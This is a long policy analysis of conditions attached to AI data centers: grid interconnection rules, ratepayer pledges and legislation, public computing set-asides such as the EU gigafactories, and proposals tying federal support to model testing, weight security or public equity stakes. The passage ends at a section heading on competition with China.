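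The orders did not themselves change any tariff, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) points out. FERC took no action outside the six regions, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Energy analysts cited in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) think this approach protects the commission, for now, from lawsuits over its authority. Most of the operators filed their proposals in mid-November.

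In August 2026, the grid operator PJM proposed that new large customers either bring their own power supply or accept an interim service under which utilities would cut their power before cutting power to households, according to the American Public Power Association. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, including the curtailment rules, even though those rules concerned reliability, a grid operator's main job. The commission found that they intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). It allowed PJM only to start a registry of large customers. Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said that state regulators had to write that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity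 customers*).

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, President Trump proclaimed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which seven large technology and AI companies promised that their data centers would not raise household electricity bills. They made five commitments:

- to pay for all the new power generation their sites need
- to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that serve them
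- to negotiate separate rates with utilities and make minimum payments whatever they use
- to invest in local hiring and training
- to coordinate with grid operators and, where feasible, make backup generators available in emergencies

The pledge has no penalties, and nobody can sue to enforce it. An earlier draft also asked companies to voluntarily reduce demand at peak times and to become "water positive" where water is scarce, according to PYMNTS's *White House Eyes Voluntary Agreement with AI Companies on Data Center Costs* (2026). Neither promise is among the five in the final version.

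In July the White House extended the pledge to 187 utilities, electric cooperatives and developers, along with 23 governors (POWER, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*). In October the Energy Department cited the pledge in a regulatory dispute, urging PJM not to charge existing customers for 6.8 gigawatts of new capacity that PJM wanted to buy to cover a shortfall. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC had already objected to PJM's division of costs the month before. The pledge therefore supported a position that FERC had reached under existing law, and there is no sign that it changed the result.

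### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress has since made part of the pledge binding through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed 62 to 33 and Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Most of the Act speeds up permits for energy projects and limits lawsuits against them. A separate bill, which the House passed 417 to 3 in September, would only have required state regulators to consider charging large customers for grid upgrades.

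The data center clauses are mainly in section 2107. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) analyses the text the sponsors released in September. The clauses cover data centers that need 20 megawatts or more, and bar utilities from charging other customers for costs incurred only because a data center connected, including the cost of new power plants and wires. The data center owes these costs even if it closes early, and a utility must obtain financial assurances or contributions sufficient to cover them before building anything for it.

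Suppose a utility spends $300 million on a line and a substation for a data center that closes after paying $100 million. Without protection, other customers could have to pay the remaining $200 million. Under the Act the owner still owes it, but if the owner is a special purpose vehicle, it may be unable to pay. A bank's letter of credit for $300 million would cover the shortfall, but a written promise from the vehicle would not. How well the clause protects other customers therefore depends on whether regulators accept such a promise as sufficient. Utilities may not insist on a letter of credit, because those with private shareholders earn a regulated return on what they build and gain from signing a large customer.

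The sponsors present the clause as real protection for households. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said it would let Democrats start delivering on their election promises about affordability and data centers, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*. Critics mostly argue that it covers too little. Kircher and Cha (2026), in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability*, object that section 2107 covers only electricity, so a gas utility could still spread the cost of a data center's pipeline across its other customers. Senator Tim Kaine, who voted against the bill, said that rising demand pushes up power prices, according to Fox 5 DC's *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law*. Financial assurances don't prevent that, because they cover what a utility builds for a particular site, not the higher price everyone pays when power is scarce.

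In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) make the broader charge that the bill is a covert bailout, which helps an industry through looser rules instead of cash. The permitting provisions fit that description better than section 2107, which requires a firm to post security for its own power line and so bear more risk than before. NRDC also opposed the bill but accepted that it would make data centers pay for grid upgrades.

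The Act also gives states new tools. Under the September text, a state could hold an "open season", in which developers compete for a connection and the state chooses the projects that most benefit other customers. It could also put data centers in a separate class, with worse rates and lower priority than factories. An open season reverses the contest between East and West, because developers would bid against each other for a connection that one state controls.

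### Could a connection carry AI safety duties?

No tariff, federal order or bill on data center power appears to require model testing or protection of model weights. Much of the reason is utility law. The Federal Power Act requires rates and terms to be "just and reasonable" and not unduly discriminatory, which generally means that customers who cost the same to serve should get the same terms. Two 500-megawatt sites with the same pattern of demand impose the same costs, whether or not their tenants test their models. If a utility made one site wait longer for a connection because its tenant refused testing, the tenant would have a strong complaint.

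The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). Civil rights groups had asked FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination at the utilities it regulated. The Court held that the commission's duty to serve the public interest did not extend that far. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected the utilities' costs and therefore their rates. A requirement to test AI models would be further from the commission's purpose, since it would concern the conduct of a utility's customers rather than the utility.

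A legislature can change this by adding the duty to the statute. California did so in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 886. The law requires data centers that connect at high voltage to pay prevailing wages and use a skilled and trained workforce, according to Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills* (2026). Neither duty affects the cost of supplying the site with power, so the law is a useful precedent for attaching an unrelated public goal to a connection. In Congress, the *Power for the People Act*, which Senator Chris Van Hollen introduced in January 2026, would give priority in the queue to projects that meet labour standards or bring clean power and storage, according to congress.wiki's *Power for the People Act of 2026* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 8241, would declare that special queues for data centers are not unduly discriminatory even if they delay or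 deny a connection (U.S. Congress). A bill that added safety testing would need a similar provision.

Utility commissions also lack the staff to judge an AI developer's safety work, because they employ engineers, accountants and lawyers who specialise in rates. This is easier to solve than the legal problem, because a commission could require a certificate from another body, such as CAISI, and only check that it exists. The commission would still need to decide which company must provide the certificate. California's new reporting law for data centers applies to whoever oversees the daily operation of the whole facility, regardless of who rents or installs equipment there. A certificate requirement drafted that way would not apply to OpenAI at Abilene.

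Security duties connected with the grid would be easier to justify. PJM has asked FERC to approve rules on how large computing sites must respond to grid disturbances, to prevent a repeat of an incident on July 22, 2026. Hackers who took control of a gigawatt data center could deliberately cause a disturbance by switching its load on and off, so a regulator could reasonably require the operator to secure its power controls and report intrusions. These duties would help protect the grid, but they would not apply to the theft of model weights if it did not affect the power supply.

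An open season might be the most practical way to attach safety conditions. If a state had 500 megawatts to allocate and three developers wanted them, it could give extra points for an outside testing agreement, and a developer that expected to lose narrowly would have a good reason to sign one. But the Act's criterion is benefit to other electricity customers, so a state legislature would have to add safety as a separate criterion and be ready to defend it in court.

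### Generating power on site

A developer that dislikes the terms can generate its own electricity, usually from gas, as at least three of OpenAI's planned US sites will. It then needs spare generators or batteries, because it has no grid to fall back on. Suppose this costs $10 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, again an invented figure. A 500-megawatt site running constantly uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year, so it would pay about $44 million more each year. If both sources were available on the same date, the $10 million testing duty in the earlier example would not drive such a developer off the grid. If the turbines could start a year before the connection, the developer might well choose them even if the connection carried no safety duty.

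Federal policy is making it easier for data centers to choose on-site power plants. NRDC notes that the new Act speeds up permits for the gas pipelines that supply these plants, so the same law that makes grid connections more demanding also makes the main alternative quicker to build. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge also encourages companies to build their own plants. The DATA Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would exempt power suppliers that are fully off the grid from the Federal Power Act. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further, requiring new data centers to use power separate from the grid and existing ones to do so within ten years, according to E&E News' *Bipartisan bill would force data centers to find own power sources*. This would protect households' electricity bills, but regulators would have no grid connection to attach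 conditions to. Off-grid sites would still need air-quality and other environmental permits, which state and local officials control.

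## Reserving computing capacity for public use

A set-aside is a condition that reserves time on a supported machine for researchers, small firms or public bodies. A government that offers a grid connection can ask for computing time in return. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that on November 26, 2026, Portugal's cabinet guaranteed a planned AI data center a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes (roughly 260 megawatts) if the project wins an EU competition. Under the competition's rules, governments that help pay for a site receive part of its computing time.

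### What a set-aside has to settle

A government first chooses between reserving a share of the machine's capacity and reserving a fixed number of hours. A share grows if the operator adds chips, while a fixed number of hours stays the same if the operator builds less than planned.

The contract also needs a price, which could be zero, the cost of running the chips or a discounted market rate. If the operator chooses the users, it will tend to favour firms that might later become customers. A public panel can favour research with no commercial prospects but usually takes longer.

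Priority matters most when the machine is full. Researchers with reserved hours can then run their jobs while paying customers wait, but researchers with interruptible access get only the chips nobody else wants, which may be none for weeks.

Finally, the contract has to specify the chip generation. If it counts only chip-hours, the operator can supply all of them from its oldest equipment, and an hour on an Nvidia A100 from 2020 provides far less computing power than an hour on a current chip. Giving public users the same mix of chips as paying customers would solve this. The small-firm clause in Biden's January 2025 order did not settle any of these points.

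### The EU's AI factories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, has selected 19 "AI factories", which are public supercomputers with support services for companies. It expects the largest to have around 25,000 advanced chips each (*AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Applicants use different routes depending on how many GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour) they want.

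| Route | Meant for | Size | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and beginners | Small | 2 working days, first come, first served |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Large AI models and applications | More than 50,000 GPU hours, for up to a year | Depends on several cut-off dates |
| Regular | Research projects | Large, for a year | 4 months of peer review |
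| Extreme Scale | High-impact research | Extremely large, for a year | 6 months of peer review |

The three industrial routes are free for small AI firms, while other companies pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, a page from the supercomputer centre in Finland. Research access to older machines often comes from a fixed share of capacity. For example, IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* reports that the Czech centre that runs Karolina reserves 35% of its capacity for EuroHPC's calls.

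### Paying for a share of a gigafactory

Private consortia will build and run the planned "gigafactories", which are about four times larger, with more than 100,000 chips and a cost of €4–5 billion each. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment if one or more member states contribute at least as much. The public share of computing time is proportional to the public funding.

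Suppose the computing equipment costs €2.5 billion and everything else, including five years of electricity and staff, costs €2 billion. The EU and the host state each pay €425 million. Together they cover 34% of the equipment cost and receive 34% of the computing time. The consortium pays about 81% of the total cost and keeps 66% of the computing time.

The regulation also allows the public side to buy time in advance instead of equipment, and EuroHPC chose this method. The amount of time then depends on the hourly price, which the regulation leaves to the contracts. The 100,000 chips could provide 4.38 billion chip-hours over five years. At an assumed €3 an hour, the same €850 million would buy 283 million of them, or about 6.5% of the site's capacity. Commercial rent also has to cover power, buildings, profit and the risk of idle chips, so a government gets far less time by renting than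 by investing the same amount.

In Mazzucato and Rodrik's sense, a purchase at the full market price is hardly a condition, because the company only delivers what the government has paid for. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as an "anchor customer". The consortium does accept duties that go further. A public governance body must approve any change in ultimate ownership or control, and any access agreement with a foreign entity that raises security concerns. The article on gigafactories does not require anyone to test the models that run there, although the EU's AI Act applies to developers separately.

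Public bodies can use the EU's own share of computing time free, and so can small and growing firms for their own innovation. Research projects with EU funding get guaranteed availability and scheduling priority. By January 31 each year, the operator must send EuroHPC an audit report on the use of EU time. If one type of user gets much less than it needs, the governing board must correct the imbalance. The arrangement lasts at least five years, and longer if the operator substantially upgrades its equipment.

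### A call with postponed deadlines

EuroHPC opened the competition on July 30, 2026, for up to seven sites, with bids due on November 12. Three weeks before that date it had received none, and it moved the deadline to December 3, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). Consortia tend to submit large bids in the final days, so the lack of bids at that point is weak evidence of low interest. EuroHPC then set separate deadlines for the two funding categories. It moved the Lot 1 deadline to February 4, 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On November 25 it gave Lot 2 bidders, who include the Spanish and Portuguese consortia, until December 30.

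The bidders' complaints are more informative than the missed dates. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting, describes three participants who doubt that enough companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They also object to a requirement to split capacity equally between training models and running them, because they estimate that training makes up 30% of current demand and running models 70%. Only €1 billion of the €5 billion the EU has promised is available now. The rest depends on a budget for 2028 onward that governments have not yet agreed on.

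The French cloud company OVHcloud has a commercial interest in the terms, but its reasons fit the acceptance rule. In *AI Gigafactory*, the company's head writes that it already has 250 megawatts available for AI chips, that demand within any single country is too low, and that the public order is "symbolic". For a company in that position, A is high, and a modest purchase with many duties attached adds little to V.

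### American schemes

The Energy Department has tried a different exchange, offering a site, power and expertise in return for a share of the computing time. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. An official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power. A day later the department announced a similar project with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, where the largest machine, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. The value of the department's share depends on how the time is split, whose work gets priority and what happens when one side wants the whole machine.

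The National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, run by the National Science Foundation with other agencies and private partners. Researchers apply for computing time that agencies and companies contribute. Nvidia's initial contribution was worth $30 million, including $24 million in computing and the rest in software. Companies gave this time voluntarily and could stop when the pilot ended, so the program secured no lasting right to it.

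New York's Empire AI provides computing capacity without a commercial operator. The state committed up to $275 million, and a group of universities and private donors added more than $125 million, to build a shared machine at the University at Buffalo for researchers at the member institutions. These researchers do not compete with paying customers for time, but the budget limits the machine's size, and researchers elsewhere have no right to use it.

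### What 5% of a large site would be worth

If a government asked a 100,000-chip data center to reserve 5% of its capacity, the center would set aside 5,000 chips. Running 8,760 hours a year, they would provide 43.8 million chip-hours. Rental prices vary with the chip, contract length and supplier, so the values below use a range of assumed prices.

| Assumed price per chip-hour | Value per year | Value over five years |
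|---|---|---|
| $2 | $88 million | $438 million |
| $3 | $131 million | $657 million |
| $4 | $175 million | $876 million |

The five-year figures are probably too high, because the rent on a given chip usually falls as newer ones appear.

The set-aside is large by research standards. It would cover 876 of the biggest Fast Lane awards every year. Four European start-ups that won an EU competition for large AI models were awarded 8 million GPU hours, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025), and the set-aside would supply more than five times as much each year. EuroHPC JU (2025) counted 30,324 AI chips in its network, with another 27,104 due soon. The 5,000 reserved chips would equal about 9% of the combined total, and a larger share of the computing power if they were newer.

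The cost of a set-aside is also large compared with the usual support. The Texas sales tax exemption saves a company $156 million on $2.5 billion of equipment. If the data center is full and rents its chips at $3 an hour each, a 5% set-aside with priority costs the operator the same amount in about 14 months. An operator in that position would not accept the set-aside in return for the exemption alone.

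Interruptible access would cost the operator less. If public users run only on chips that would otherwise sit idle, the operator loses roughly the cost of the electricity. EuroHPC's figure of 100–250 megawatts per gigafactory implies 1 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, electricity for 43.8 million chip-hours costs between $4 million and $11 million a year. A government could reserve 1% of capacity with full priority, for work that can't wait, and ask for another 4% from idle capacity.

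### Who gets the time

In its first five years EuroHPC awarded more than 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, in fields from climate science to aerospace and AI. A node is one computer in the cluster, often with several chips, so node hours can't be converted directly into chip-hours. Projects usually use less time than they are awarded, because they start late or their code fails, but EuroHPC's account of the five years gives no figure for unused time. The yearly audits of the gigafactories should produce such a figure. A contract could return any hours not booked within, say, 30 days to the operator, which would lower C without taking anything from active researchers.

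The account also lists no time specifically for AI safety research. Safety researchers can apply through the general routes, where they compete with projects in climate modelling and drug discovery. The American pilot made safe and trustworthy AI one of its first priorities, but a priority in a call for proposals doesn't guarantee any hours. A government that wants the set-aside to produce safety research would do better to reserve part of it for that purpose. A fifth of the 5%, for example, would give safety researchers 8.8 million chip-hours a year.

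The speed of allocation matters too. Four months of peer review is too slow for someone who wants to test a newly released model, but a two-day check can't judge the quality of the proposed work. Giving a few trusted institutes a standing allocation would avoid choosing between speed and careful review. Free computing time is also not enough to study many of the most capable models closely, because their weights are private and researchers would still need the developer's permission.

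### Objections

Operators object that public users displace paying work. This is true when a machine is full, and the operator loses the rent shown above. The objection is weaker when a site opens, because a new data center may take months to fill. The EU's approach addresses the objection by paying for the time, but the public could have spent that money at any cloud company. The purchase still has an added benefit if it persuades investors to finance a site that would not otherwise exist.

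EuroHPC seems to have responded to the opposite worry, that the public will get old chips. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that Brussels is demanding more powerful chips, which pushes consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. This keeps the computing time reserved for the public valuable but makes bidding more expensive. Training a frontier model requires the newest hardware, but much safety research may not, because older chips are enough to study a small model or run a fixed set of tests.

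Dependence on vendors is harder to fix with a contract. European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports gigafactories as a way to avoid relying solely on technology providers outside the EU. Yet the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the hardware. The regulation requires stronger conflict-of-interest safeguards when a supplier belongs to the consortium, and it lets EuroHPC negotiate joint purchasing contracts for chips. These measures reduce a single supplier's influence over a site, but they don't give Europe another source of advanced chips. Free computing time on Nvidia chips can also deepen the dependence by training researchers on Nvidia's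 software.

### The case for public ownership

AI Now Institute would go much further than a set-aside. If Congress will not ban data centers from federal land, the group wants public research institutions to own and operate every one built there. These institutions would support research that doesn't depend on ever-larger models, along with other science that needs big computers. AI Now Institute also proposes a separate list of conditions for federally supported private data centers, on matters from executive pay to diesel generators, but the list does not include a set-aside.

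Cost gives some support to public ownership. At EuroHPC's estimate of €4–5 billion for 100,000 chips, a public site with 5,000 would cost about €200–250 million to build, before running costs and without adjusting for the larger site's economies of scale. Renting the same chips for five years at €3 an hour would cost €657 million. Ownership also prevents commercial tenants from displacing researchers and removes the need to enforce an operator's promise of access. But the government would bear the loss if the chips stood idle or became outdated quickly, and would need money to replace them every few years. With a set-aside on a growing private site, the operator could pay for new chips.

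The AI Now Institute's plan would also bar several uses, including weapons research. Read strictly, the ban could exclude tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, so Congress would need to write an exception for defensive testing.

Requiring public ownership would also prevent the government from using federal land as leverage over private developers. A company that can't own or lease a data center on a federal site will build on private land, where neither the set-aside nor any other lease condition would apply. The government could combine the two approaches by owning a modest machine for research that needs guaranteed access and bargaining for time at private data centers when a project needs more chips than that machine has.

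## Proposals since 2025 to tie federal support to safety and public benefit

The AI Now Institute has proposed the longest American list of conditions on support for AI data centers, though it would rather end that support. It wants Congress to repeal federal tax breaks for data centers and announce that it will not rescue failing AI companies. The institute offers its conditions as a fallback for any support that remains and says nobody should use them to justify more. Other proposals would trade speed for security, halt construction until Congress passes safeguards, or give the public shares in the developers, but few would require model testing.

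### Conditions on all federal support

The conditions would apply to grants, loans, tax breaks, faster permits and federally backed infrastructure. A company that repeatedly broke its commitments would face automatic clawbacks, lose the support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more. AI Now Institute wants a federal agency to enforce the reporting duties but does not name one.

Some of the terms respond to weaknesses in the CHIPS Act. The ban on buybacks would cover all of a company's money, not only the award. The institute cites BAE Systems, which received a $35 million chip award during a share repurchase programme worth billions.

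Many companies would probably refuse the bargain. Since July 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment in the first year, which the institute counts as support. On $10 billion of equipment, the deduction saves $2.1 billion in tax at the 21% corporate rate. Taking it all in the first year instead of in five equal yearly deductions is worth about $225 million, assuming 6% interest. But a company that accepted the conditions would have to give up state and local tax breaks, and the Texas sales tax exemption on the same equipment is worth $625 million. A Texas developer that wanted nothing else from the federal government would do better to decline the federal benefit, and would then not be bound by any of the conditions.

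The pay limit would also give companies a reason to refuse support. No senior executive of a company that builds, finances or operates a supported data center could make more than $5 million, including shares, until the government had comprehensive rules on data centers in place. At the Abilene campus, the limit would cover JPMorgan, a lender that left the bank rescue soon after Congress tightened the rescue's pay limits. Refusals would matter little to the institute, which wants less support anyway, but they would be a problem for a government that hoped to use the support to change how companies behave.

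None of the conditions concerns model testing or the security of model weights, but one would help a government add such requirements. Before a data center opened, its owner would have to list in a public database every company involved, from shell companies and lenders to operators and end users. Had this rule applied at Abilene, officials would have known to approach OpenAI as well as the owner of the land. An agency could suspend or revoke the permit of a company that failed to disclose.

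AI Now Institute's *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land* would bar agencies from leasing federal land to private data center developers. The institute argues that AI has shown no clear public benefit and that nobody has settled how to supply data centers reliably with the resources they need. The ban would also cover easements (rights to cross land) for pipelines and other energy projects that serve a data center. In Nevada, where the federal government owns about 80% of the land, that could stop projects on private sites too. Developers can usually find another parcel but may have only one practical route for a gas pipeline. The government might therefore be able to attach stricter conditions to easements than to leases, but a ban would give up that leverage.

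### Speed in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed offering developers faster permits and power in exchange for strong security. This exchange meets the acceptance rule, C < V − A, more easily than most, because speed raises V and developers benefit from some of their own security spending.

How well the trade works depends on the security standard and on when someone checks compliance. RAND's five levels could serve as the standard. The check should come before the utility switches on the power, while the government still has something to withhold. A bond like the Army's could cover later breaches.

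The most complete set of safety terms is slightly older. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed making access to the newest AI chips conditional on government oversight. The duties would grow stricter in four stages:

- A developer would notify the government before a frontier training run, and later submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plants do.
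- It would report how it protects its model weights, with RAND's levels as a possible basis for binding rules.
- Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centers use their chips, and could eventually inspect the sites.
- Independent bodies would test each model, and regulators could eventually refuse its release.

Under Belfield's plan, regulators would halt training runs that broke the rules and could penalise both the developer and the data center. Chips are also much harder to replace than land. But American companies buy their chips from Nvidia and its rivals, not from the US government, so the government would need a new law to withhold them. The scheme would then work more like a licence than a condition on support. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing the most computing power. Developers who learned to train dangerous models on fewer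 chips could avoid its requirements.

### A halt until Congress acts

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had announced the plan with him, introduced the House version, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, on June 24 with nine co-sponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

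Under U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the halt would cover sites above 20 megawatts that have very dense server racks or liquid cooling, and any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It would end only when Congress had passed laws that meet a list of demands and expressly lift it. Those laws would have to:

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective"
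- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- stop new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- let affected communities reject a data center
- guarantee union jobs and forbid any government subsidy for the sites

The bill would reverse the usual exchange by withholding permission to build, which would give the whole industry a reason to want safety legislation. A company could escape an ordinary condition by building abroad, but the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. That would lower A, the value of the best alternative in the acceptance rule. The ban would affect allies as well as China, but it would not cover chips that other countries make themselves.

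The bill's enforcement terms are weak for such a sweeping rule. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine. On safety, the bill only instructs a later Congress to decide what requirements a product must meet. Because the later laws would have to forbid subsidies, the government would also have no subsidies to attach conditions to.

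The Los Angeles Times article *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to advance because most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows no action on either version since its referral to committee. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

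### What developers have offered

Frontier developers have mostly proposed ways to share money. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could finance a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

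In July the Financial Times reported a more specific idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Leading AI companies would each give 5% of their shares to a government fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The fund would be modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Financial Express' *Why does OpenAI want the US government to own a 5% stake* says the talks were still conceptual and that it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would join. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports instead that OpenAI would donate between 1% and 5%, after more than a year of discussions with the White House.

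The public would receive little cash at first. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) put Anthropic's recent valuation at $965 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $48 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7.

The reports mention no voting, board or inspection rights for the government. Even with ordinary voting rights, a 5% stake would rarely decide a vote. Shareholders in many American companies can ask to see some corporate records for a proper purpose, but that right does not extend to testing a model. The government's stake of about 10% in Intel gave it little influence. OpenAI would presumably gain goodwill in Washington, which makes the 5% stake closer to a gift than to a payment for any particular support.

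### Sanders's 50% stake

Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would take a half stake in companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, through a one-time tax payable in shares. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists AI data centers, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics among the activities that count. A company such as Google would first have to separate its AI business from the rest, and would owe no tax until it had done so. The bill text, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also taxes shares that a company issues later, including those it gives employees, apparently to stop companies from diluting the public's half.

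Sanders estimates that the fund would hold almost $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. But the fund could not sell shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. Because many AI companies are not yet profitable, as he concedes, the payments could be much smaller for years.

A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the shares. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and to promote policies that help them. With exactly half of the votes, it could defeat a shareholder resolution but could not pass one without votes from other shareholders.

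Board seats would matter more than shares, because shareholders don't normally vote on whether to release a model. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*, written before the bill appeared, describes equal board representation for the government. Directors can usually see a company's internal records, so public directors could probably read safety test results. The accounts of the bill describe no separate right to inspect or test models.

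The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objects that federal representatives on every AI company's board would share an agenda and so encourage rivals to coordinate. American antitrust law already bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitive conduct, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this. Some people worried about AI safety would see a common owner as an advantage, since it could make every developer delay a dangerous release at once. It is unclear whether the bill's ban would allow such a delay.

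Critics cited in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* note that Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders praises, owns no more than 10% of any listed company. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) that the bill would also create a new regulatory regime for the technology industry.

Ownership also gives the government a reason to avoid safety measures that cost money. If a delayed release cut Anthropic's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $4.8 billion and a 50% stake about $48 billion. The government can influence a developer without owning shares. Financial Express reported that in June 2026 Anthropic temporarily suspended access to its latest models after officials, citing national security, directed it to restrict access for certain foreign nationals.

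### Tests, standards and remedies

The proposals differ most in how precisely they define what a company must do and what happens if it doesn't.

| Proposal | What the company gets | Who enforces it | Safety test | Security standard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on federal AI investment | Existing federal support | An unnamed agency | None | None | Automatic repayment, then exclusion |
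| Chip access for oversight | The newest chips in large numbers | Regulators and independent auditors | Outside tests before release | RAND's levels as a starting point | Halted training runs and sanctions |
| Construction moratorium | Permission to build again | Energy Department | Federal approval, with no test defined | None | Inspections and refused permits, but no fine |
| 5% stake | Nothing stated | Nobody | None | None | None |
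| 50% stake | Nothing, since it is a tax | Seven-member commission | None | None | Votes against harmful decisions |

Only the chip proposal has all three elements, and it is a research paper that leaves much of the detail to regulators. The AI Now Institute's conditions have the strongest remedies but apply them to jobs, energy and finance. The moratorium includes safety as a goal and requires an approval process but does not define it. A bill that combined the institute's repayment rules with Belfield's tests would be stronger than either, but companies would be more likely to refuse the support.

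### The case against any support

Some progressives in the House oppose rescuing the industry on any terms. A draft resolution from Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, says Congress must refuse new money or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies that face collapse because of stress in the AI market, and instead help the Americans harmed by the collapse. The resolution argues that AI companies have borrowed heavily in opaque private markets, often many times their expected revenue. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* reported in late October 2026 that the sponsors had not yet introduced the resolution. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won control, or sooner.

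The resolution is nonbinding and concerns companies in a crisis, so it would not affect tax exemptions or permits for healthy ones. Its main value would be as a warning to lenders, who charge too little for risky loans when they expect a rescue. A believable refusal to rescue companies would make lenders more careful now.

A promise never to rescue AI companies is hard to make believable. In 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Such a promise would also give up the government's chance to bargain when its position is strongest. A government that expects to break the promise would do better to write its conditions in advance, including safety duties that continue after the companies repay the support.

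AI Now Institute argues that the government has already begun bailing out AI companies. Its examples include federal investments in these companies and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centers. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was not close to collapse. These measures are ordinary subsidies, and the stronger objection to them is that companies might have built the same projects anyway.

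### Speed against China

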